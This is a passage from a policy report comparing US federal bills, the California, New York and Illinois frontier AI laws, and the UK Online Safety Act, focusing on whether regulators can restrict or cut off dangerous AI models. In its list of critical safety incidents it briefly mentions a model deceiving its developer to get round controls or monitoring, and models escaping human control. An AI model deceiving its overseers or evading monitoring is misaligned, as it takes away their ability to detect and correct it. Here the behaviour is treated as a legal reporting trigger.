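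These objections are good reasons to limit the power but weaker reasons to have none, because without legislation the government would be left with export law and private pressure. Of the two House bills, the FRONTIER Act has time limits, written reasons and a way for the company to get its model back, while the Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court as soon as it received an order. A bill that combined these provisions and accepted strong test evidence as a trigger would deal with an underestimated model better than either bill would.

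### Prospects in Congress

The bills have made little progress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science committee had advanced Obernolte's bill to write the government's AI testing centre into law and authorise its funding. The FRONTIER Act was still with its two committees in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee vote that month and new language on keeping models contained during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

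The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress where Trump's party controls neither chamber. That may help proposals to constrain the administration's use of its powers, but Trump could veto them. The FRONTIER Act would also face a dispute over state powers, because it would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in several of the areas it covers.

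## What US state laws require, and what they do not allow

While federal bills stalled, three states passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a heavily revised version in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report certain incidents. None of the laws lets an official take a dangerous model off the market.

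### Which companies and models the laws cover

The laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at its universities.

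A model trained with less computation than this is not subject to the duties for frontier models, however capable it is. New York's original bill also covered some smaller models made by distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the final law does not. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but cannot change them itself.

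Smaller companies that train a frontier model must publish a basic report on it and report incidents. In all three states, however, the penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital might therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal gang directed the model through it step by step.

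### What each law requires

The table compares the texts of the three laws. The California text is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York text is the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
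|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Review of the safety framework | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| New or substantially modified model | Public report by the time of release | Public report by the time of release | Public report by the time of release |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
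| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

A large developer's framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside testers and responds to incidents. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The laws do not prescribe particular tests. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes this about the California and New York laws.

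Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

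The last kind requires no injury, but excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived their developer, OpenAI, in this way.

Suppose a developer learns on the morning of Monday 4 January 2027 that it lost control of a model and someone was hurt. It must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning, and to California by 19 January. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than the five days the EU's Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach, but New York doesn't require developers to report most breaches that injure nobody.

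### Which duties continue after launch

Developers must publish a report on a model when they launch it. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside testers. Developers must publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A developer does not have to publish a new report when someone else's software improves the model, because the developer has not modified it.

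The yearly review continues after launch, but it covers the framework and not each model, so a company could conclude that its testing policy is still sensible without retesting any released model. The large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a new danger in a model that is also on sale, but the duty does not cover assessments of risk from customers' use.

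The duty to comply with the framework is probably the most useful continuing duty. A company that promised to retest its models whenever much better tools appear can be fined for failing to do so, but the risk of a fine is much lower if it promised only to test "as appropriate".

The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that learned its model had become much better at hacking would risk breaking this rule if it kept telling customers that tests had found no serious danger. It is less clear whether the developer would have to correct a report that was accurate when published, because the rule exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

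In the earlier example, the free hacking tool would not by itself require the developer to publish a new report or file an incident report, even if the model was above the compute threshold. The developer would have to retest the model only if its own framework required it.

Illinois's audits should make such promises harder to ignore. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, and cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An auditor could therefore reveal that a company skipped a promised test, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe.

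New York could require more reporting without a new statute. The office that administers the RAISE Act, within the state's Department of Financial Services, can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to require developers to report promptly when a released model crosses one of their own danger thresholds. The state would then learn of the problem, but the requirement would not give it the power to restrict the model.

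### No power to remove a model

None of the three texts lets an official suspend, restrict, withdraw or recall a model because it is dangerous. California's legislature said that incident reports would help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge, but SB 53 doesn't give the government a way to act on the model itself. The only injunctions it mentions protect employees against retaliation for reporting problems.

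Section 1427 of the amended RAISE Act, on violations, provides only for financial penalties, although Gluck lists injunctions among the Act's remedies.

The registration rules in New York and Illinois come closest to a ban on operating a model. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a company with a very dangerous model can meet the requirement by completing it correctly. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

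The larger penalties are also small for the leading companies. A developer that earned $30 million a day from a model would make $1 million in 48 minutes.

### Two provisions that lawmakers gave up

California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a covered model, developers had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under their control. They also had to describe when they would shut the model down and consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement did not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

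The bill prohibited developers from using a model commercially or making it available if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. It gave no official the power to shut down a model directly, but it allowed the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction. If a released model proved too dangerous, a judge could probably have ordered the developer to stop supplying it, and the developer would already have had the technical means to obey. The bill also required developers to re-evaluate their models' capabilities every year, which SB 53 does not.

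Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller models could be just as dangerous, and did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The message did not mention shutdowns or injunctions. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties and none of SB 1047's strongest remedies.

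Lawmakers weakened even SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. To address opponents' concerns, they removed compulsory audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

New York made a similar choice. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a bill the legislature passed in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined deployment to include using a model and making it available to others, so the ban could arguably have applied to a model already on sale. The bill also allowed injunctions and penalties of up to $30 million, and required a yearly review that accounted for changes in models' capabilities.

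Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and she signed it on 27 March. It repealed the original article and replaced it with one that contained neither the ban nor the injunctions. The original was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so the ban was apparently in force for eight days.

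The amendment was meant to bring New York closer to California, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) had identified the ban as a key difference between the two states' bills. The ban was therefore dropped to align the two states, but this does not show whether Hochul thought the ban itself was a bad idea.

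### What a court could still order

All three laws preserve remedies under other laws, and state attorneys general already have broad powers to protect consumers. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court prohibit unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. New York's Attorney General can seek an injunction against repeated fraud or illegality in business, and the Illinois Attorney General can seek one against unfair or deceptive practices. These laws were not written for AI, but they have no general exemption for chatbot companies.

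California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, threatened xAI with such a case in January 2026. Users of its chatbot, Grok, had been turning photographs of women and children into sexual images. Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January, and the same day the social network X said it was restricting Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. Two days later Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, citing state laws on sexual images and unfair competition.

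The immediate outcome was that the company restricted one feature before any court had ruled. The restriction only partly worked, since Reuters journalists still obtained sexualised images of people in tests published in early February. But Bonta did not need a special AI law to act, and customers could keep using Grok for other purposes.

An attorney general's case for restricting a model is easier to make when the model's output is itself illegal. An attorney general who wanted to restrict a model because it had become good at hacking would have to identify an unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice. A false claim about the model's safeguards might qualify, but the company might only have to correct the claim, as in an FTC case. If the company knew that criminals were using the model to attack hospitals and did nothing, the case for restricting the dangerous feature would be much stronger.

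California's Attorney General might also combine SB 53 with the state's Unfair Competition Law, which can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. If a developer had promised in its framework to suspend a model above a certain danger threshold, the Attorney General could argue that breaking the promise violated SB 53 and ask a court to enforce the promise. The developer would respond that SB 53 provides only for fines. SB 53's clause preserving other remedies supports the Attorney General, but the argument appears untested, and it would not help if the developer had never promised to suspend anything.

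### Federal efforts to override state laws

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July.

President Trump then tried to discourage state regulation through an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, but he used this one to set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, tell the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threaten to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also called for a federal law that would replace many state rules but spare child-safety laws.

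New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following year. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

In early December 2026, California's law was in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. No federal statute had overridden any of the three. The FRONTIER Act would override some of the duties they impose, but Congress had not passed it. The Justice Department could still challenge a state law, for instance by arguing that it burdens trade between states too heavily.

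California and New York can also let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal standards. Illinois would accept an equivalent federal scheme in place of its whole Act, but only if that scheme required independent audits. The voluntary White House Accord probably does not qualify, despite its outside auditors.

### Disclosure or a power to recall

The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's approach to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. Illinois likewise does not decide which models are good or bad. This is practical because a state emergency agency is poorly equipped to decide whether a test result shows a real danger. Disclosure also produces evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules.

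A recall by one state could affect the whole country. If Illinois recalled a model and the developer could not reliably identify users there, the developer might have to switch it off for everyone, much as Anthropic did after the export-control order. If all fifty states had their own recall powers, they might also reach different conclusions about the same model, whereas a developer can publish one framework for all of them.

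The securities comparison is imperfect because investors mainly risk their own money, while a cyberattack may harm a hospital's patients even if neither they nor the hospital chose to use the model. Publishing the model's risks does little to protect those patients. California also keeps individual incident reports out of public records, and its yearly summaries will contain only anonymised, combined information. Securities regulation also gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission emergency power to suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days.

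Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to suspending a model above a 35% success rate takes on a legal risk it could avoid with a vaguer commitment. Audits cannot correct this, because the auditor checks whether the company kept its own promises.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred the original RAISE bill for this reason. The advocacy group argued that requiring companies to have reasonable safeguards, and barring them from releasing unreasonably risky models, would provide "recourse against companies that fail to protect the public". It also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce safety standards.

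The case against letting state agencies order recalls is fairly strong, because the agencies have limited expertise and a recall would affect the whole country. The case is weaker against the original RAISE bill, under which the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable. The company could have challenged the evidence and proposed a narrower remedy, such as letting only vetted customers use the model for cybersecurity work.

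## The UK Online Safety Act, AI chatbots and Ofcom's power to cut off a service

No UK statute lets an official order the withdrawal of an AI model. The nearest equivalent is a set of court orders under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, called business disruption measures, which can cut a website or app off from payments, advertising, search results or British internet users. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Act and applies to the courts for these orders.

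The Act regulates online services and the content people find on them. A social network can breach the Act by failing to deal with illegal sexual images, whichever model produced them, but a company does not breach it merely by running a model that is good at hacking. The AI Security Institute tests models for such abilities, but it needs companies to give it access and has no statutory power to restrict the models.

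### Which chatbots the Act covers

Most of the Act's duties apply to user-to-user services and search services. On a user-to-user service, one user can encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared. A search service includes a search engine, which Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* defines as a function that lets users search more than one website or database. Services that publish pornography have a separate duty to keep children away from it.

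Ofcom first explained how these categories apply to AI in November 2024, in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It wrote the letter after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and after people created chatbots that imitated dead children. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) describes a later explainer in which Ofcom uses the same categories and accepts that many standalone chatbots fall outside them.

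| What the chatbot does | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Lets users share its answers or images with other users, for example in a group chat | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
| Lets users create characters that other people can talk to | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
| Searches several websites to answer a question | Yes, as a search service |
| Generates pornographic images | Yes, under the duty to keep children out |
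| Talks privately to one person and does none of these things | No |

The Act may cover only part of what a chatbot does. If a user posts a conversation where others can read it, the user-to-user duties cover that conversation, but apparently not private ones. A chatbot that counts as a search service has to assess fewer risks. Under Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026), it has to assess only the illegal content that people might find through it, while user-to-user services also have to assess the risk that people will use them to commit or facilitate crimes.

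ChatGPT is hard to classify under the Act because it can search the web but often answers without doing so. Figueiredo (2025) reported in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* that Ofcom admitted it was unclear how the Act applies to such chatbots. A provider therefore can't be sure of its duties until Ofcom examines its service.

The Act's duties do not apply to a closed chatbot, such as an app that lets one person talk to a companion character without web search, sharing or pornography. If the character encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the conversation may do as much harm as a post on a suicide forum, which the Act does cover.

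### What changed in 2026

The government promised on 16 February 2026 to close this gap by extending the illegal-content duties to chatbot providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April but does not impose those duties itself. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that day that chatbots were "set to be" brought within the rules.

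Instead, it amends section 216 of the Online Safety Act so that ministers can impose duties by regulation. The amendment, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, covers harm from illegal AI-generated content and from "the use of AI services for the commission or facilitation of priority offences". Priority offences are the crimes the Online Safety Act treats as most important for online services, such as terrorism and fraud. The regulations could therefore apply to a private conversation in which a chatbot helps someone commit fraud, even if nobody shares the conversation.

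In May, Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* still predicted that the government would use this power later. The illegal-content duties do not apply to a closed chatbot until regulations are in force.

Lawyers' accounts differ on whether the new Act also makes it a crime to supply an unsafe chatbot. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. The House of Lords approved such an offence on 18 March, but RPC, in *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, expected the government to oppose it in the Commons and extend the Online Safety Act instead. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), written after the Act became law, lists narrower offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child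 sexual abuse material. Osborne Clarke's account seems more likely to be right because it fits the government's stated preference.

A second new law may affect more chatbots. Section 70 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) lets ministers make providers of internet services prevent or restrict children's access. A closed chatbot is an internet service, so ministers could perhaps keep children off one while adults continued to use it.

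### The duty to keep risk assessments up to date

Section 9 of the Online Safety Act requires every user-to-user service to assess the risk of illegal content and keep the assessment up to date. The provider must also carry out a further assessment before making "any significant change" to the service's design or operation. Search services have equivalent duties.

Ofcom groups more than 130 priority offences into 18 kinds of illegal content, including child sexual abuse, intimate image abuse, fraud and encouraging suicide. The provider must rate the risk from each as negligible, low, medium or high. It must consider intended and unintended uses of the service, and evidence such as users' complaints.

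A new service has three months after launch to complete its first assessment, according to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*. A new chatbot could therefore attract millions of users before its provider has to finish assessing it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model.

After that, Ofcom recommends a review at least every 12 months. It explains in its guidance that an assessment can go out of date even if the provider changes nothing, because users' behaviour and technology change. If users discovered a way to make a chatbot produce illegal images, the duty to keep the assessment up to date should require the provider to review it. But neither the Act nor the guidance sets a deadline in days for doing so. Providers in the Act's top categories must send Ofcom a record of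 each assessment, while others need only keep one.

### Does a stronger model count as a significant change?

Ofcom's guidance gives a new machine learning model in a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see, as an example of a change that is likely to be significant. The guidance does not discuss replacing the model behind a chatbot, but that model writes the answers itself, so replacing it should affect what users see at least as much.

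Another factor in the guidance is whether a change makes existing safety measures less effective or helps "bad actors" commit offences. A stronger model might do either. For example, a filter that caught an old model's crude fake photographs might miss more realistic ones. The size of the service matters too, since a fairly minor change to a large service can have a significant effect.

The best reading is that a provider must reassess before switching to a stronger model if the switch is reasonably likely to change the risk of illegal content significantly. It does not need Ofcom's approval. A company that updates its models every few weeks could argue that Ofcom does not require a new assessment for minor or routine changes. That argument is reasonable for an update that only makes a chatbot better at arithmetic, but much less convincing for one that lets it edit photographs of real people.

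The duty falls on the company that runs the service, which may not have developed the model. If a social app rents its chatbot's model from an AI company and that company replaces the model, the app's provider is responsible for the risk assessment but may not learn of the replacement until users complain. The provider would be sensible to insist on advance notice in its contract.

### From an information notice to a fine

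Ofcom usually begins by gathering evidence. It can send a company an information notice, which the company must answer accurately, completely and on time. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to do so.

Meta, TikTok and X challenged notices that Ofcom had sent them in February 2026, but the High Court rejected their case that October. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026) reports that Ofcom had asked for detailed figures, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies argued, among other things, that Ofcom had exceeded its powers and made up its mind in advance, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). The ruling should make it harder for companies to resist similar questions about chatbots the Act covers.

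If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that a company has broken its duties, it issues a provisional notice of contravention. The company can then respond. In a case against a suicide forum, Ofcom allowed 10 working days for the response. Ofcom may next issue a confirmation decision, which can impose a fine and order the company to take specific steps. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* records a fine of £950,000, due by 12 June 2026, and an order to comply by 28 May.

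The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with £8 billion of qualifying revenue could therefore be fined up to £800 million. The EU's maximum percentage for model providers is 3%, although the two laws calculate revenue differently.

A large fine works only if Ofcom can collect it. According to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by 6 October, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, contributing £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the early cases involved small overseas services, and Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay. That group would probably include the leading AI companies.

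### Four kinds of court order

If a fine or a direction does not work, or if the danger is too urgent to wait for one, Ofcom can ask a court to act against the businesses a service depends on. The tests for such court action are in sections 144 to 147 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*.

| Order | What Ofcom must show | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Service restriction order | A continuing breach, and an order that is appropriate to prevent harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk | Businesses such as payment companies, search engines, social networks and advertising firms |
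| Interim service restriction order | A likely breach, harm too serious to wait for proof, and an apparently good case for a full order | The same businesses |
| Access restriction order | A continuing breach, and significant harm that a service restriction order has not prevented or probably would not prevent | Internet providers and app stores |
| Interim access restriction order | A likely breach, harm too serious to wait for proof, and the same reasons for thinking that a service restriction order is not enough | Internet providers and app stores |

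A continuing breach alone is normally not enough to justify either full order. Ofcom must also show, for instance, that the provider ignored a confirmation decision or would probably ignore one, or that the risk justifies going to court before issuing one. If a service restriction order, the milder measure, would probably fail, Ofcom can apply directly for an access restriction order.

Every full order must have an end date and, as far as possible, affect only UK users. Under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, an access restriction must also avoid blocking other internet services where possible. An interim order lasts until its end date, or earlier if the court makes a full order against the same businesses or dismisses the application for one.

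For a hosted chatbot, a block by internet providers would work much like a withdrawal and recall within the UK, but without requiring the chatbot's provider to do anything. The model would keep running for the rest of the world, and British companies that had built it into other products could keep using it there.

The Act might also let a court order an AI company to stop supplying its model to one chatbot app, while the company's other customers kept the model. Section 144 applies to any business whose service "facilitates the provision of the regulated service", and the businesses it names are only examples. An AI company that rents its model to a chatbot app seems to fit this description. This reading appears untested, and the order would still require a breach by the app.

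### The investigation of X over Grok

xAI offers its chatbot Grok as a separate service, and the social network X also has a version built in. In response to the sexualised images that California's attorney general later investigated, Ofcom gave X until 9 January 2026 to explain what it had done to comply with the Act, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

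One question in Ofcom's investigation into X was whether the company had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom's answer could show how the duty to reassess applies when a social network adds or upgrades an AI model.

On 3 February, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom said the law limited its ability to investigate illegal images created with standalone chatbots. Ofcom could therefore examine how X dealt with an image that spread on its network, but not how xAI's separate service had produced that image.

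According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced on 17 February that it would audit X and Grok during February and March, using accounts and devices that its researchers controlled. Such an audit tests a service as users encounter it. The EU's power to evaluate a model goes much further, because the Commission can demand access to the weights.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), explains that X's age checks had sometimes let unverified accounts see pornography, and that X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

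The case was still open in early December, almost 11 months after it began. Ofcom had not announced a provisional notice against X, but aimed to publish an update before the end of the year. X's January restrictions on Grok's image editing cannot be attributed to Ofcom alone, because California was investigating at the same time.

Ofcom has also pursued smaller AI services over pornography. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to check users' ages on a site that digitally undressed people in photographs. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi, the company behind an AI companion chatbot, also over age checks. Neither case concerned whether a model had proved more capable than its developer expected.

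### Why Ofcom has not yet cut off a service

Ofcom does not appear to have obtained any business disruption orders by early December 2026. Griffiths's October letter discusses the orders at length but mentions none that a court had granted. Ofcom came close to obtaining one in its case against the suicide forum, and that case shows why the power is hard to use.

In 2025, the forum became the first service Ofcom investigated under the Act. Reports link it to more than 130 deaths in the UK. After fining its provider in May 2026, Ofcom prepared to ask a court to block the site. The provider then improved its geoblock, a filter that turns away visitors with British internet addresses. Ofcom (2026) announced on 20 July that it could no longer seek an order, because most UK users had lost access and the Act requires a continuing breach. The provider's failure to pay the fine was not sufficient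 grounds on its own.

Ofcom had considered asking for a conditional order that would take effect if the geoblock came down, but the Act does not provide for one. A chatbot provider could likewise remove a dangerous feature just before a hearing and restore it a month later, and Ofcom would then have to show a new breach. The threat of an order still led the forum's provider to close a route that had let registered UK users log in.

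Griffiths suggested several changes to the law. Ofcom wants to be able to seek an order before a breach resumes, or because a company has not paid a fine. It also wants an easier test for interim orders, since proving a "likely" breach takes almost as much evidence as proving an actual one. Another change would make clear that an order can cover copies of a blocked site without a new court hearing.

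### VPNs, lawful speech and delay

A VPN gets around a geoblock and often a block by internet providers, as Ofcom acknowledged in the forum's case. An order against payment companies would do little against a free chatbot but may work better than blocking for a paid one, since a VPN does not change the country that issued the customer's bank card.

Blocking a service also blocks lawful uses of it. Internet providers can usually see which website a customer visits but not which page, so they might have to block all of X to stop people using Grok on it. Millions of people would then lose a place to read news and argue about politics because of one feature. But the Act requires the court to consider UK users' rights, and it allows an order against part of a service where technically possible. These safeguards should make a judge reluctant to block a major chatbot if a narrower measure would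 work.

*Access denied*, by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, raised another concern when the Act was still a draft bill. The concern was that Ofcom would order services to scan private messages for illegal material and seek restrictions on those that refused. The final Act allows a restriction order against a service that ignores a notice to deal with terrorism or child abuse content, so the concern remains relevant to encrypted messaging apps.

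Court approval protects against these risks, but Griffiths accepts that a process led by the courts cannot be particularly fast. The US order against Anthropic took effect within hours, but no judge examined the evidence before or afterwards. As a compromise, Griffiths suggested that Ofcom could require a provider to take temporary action in urgent cases, with appropriate limits. Ofcom could then, for example, make X switch off Grok's image editing while the rest of the network stayed online. That would be faster than a court order and do less harm to lawful speech than blocking X.

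### Dangers the Act does not address

None of Ofcom's 18 kinds of priority illegal content covers cyberattacks. Providers must also consider other illegal content if they have evidence of it, but the Act counts other offences only if their victims are individuals. An attack on a hospital's network would be hard to fit into that category, and a model's untested ability to carry out such an attack is not content.

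In the earlier example of the free hacking tool, Ofcom might regulate the chatbot as a search service if customers reached the model through a chatbot that searched the web. But Ofcom would still have no clear breach to investigate, and without a breach it could not ask for an order. The AI Security Institute could confirm the result and urge the company to act, but could not compel it.

Ministers could narrow this gap without a new Act by adding offences to the priority list. Figueiredo reported in November 2025 that several large platforms would have to revise their risk assessments to reflect recent additions. If ministers added computer misuse offences and used their new power over AI services, chatbot providers might have to reduce the risk of criminals using their models for hacking. But Ofcom would still need to prove a breach before it could cut off a service, so a provider that had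 taken every step the regulations required could keep a dangerous model online.
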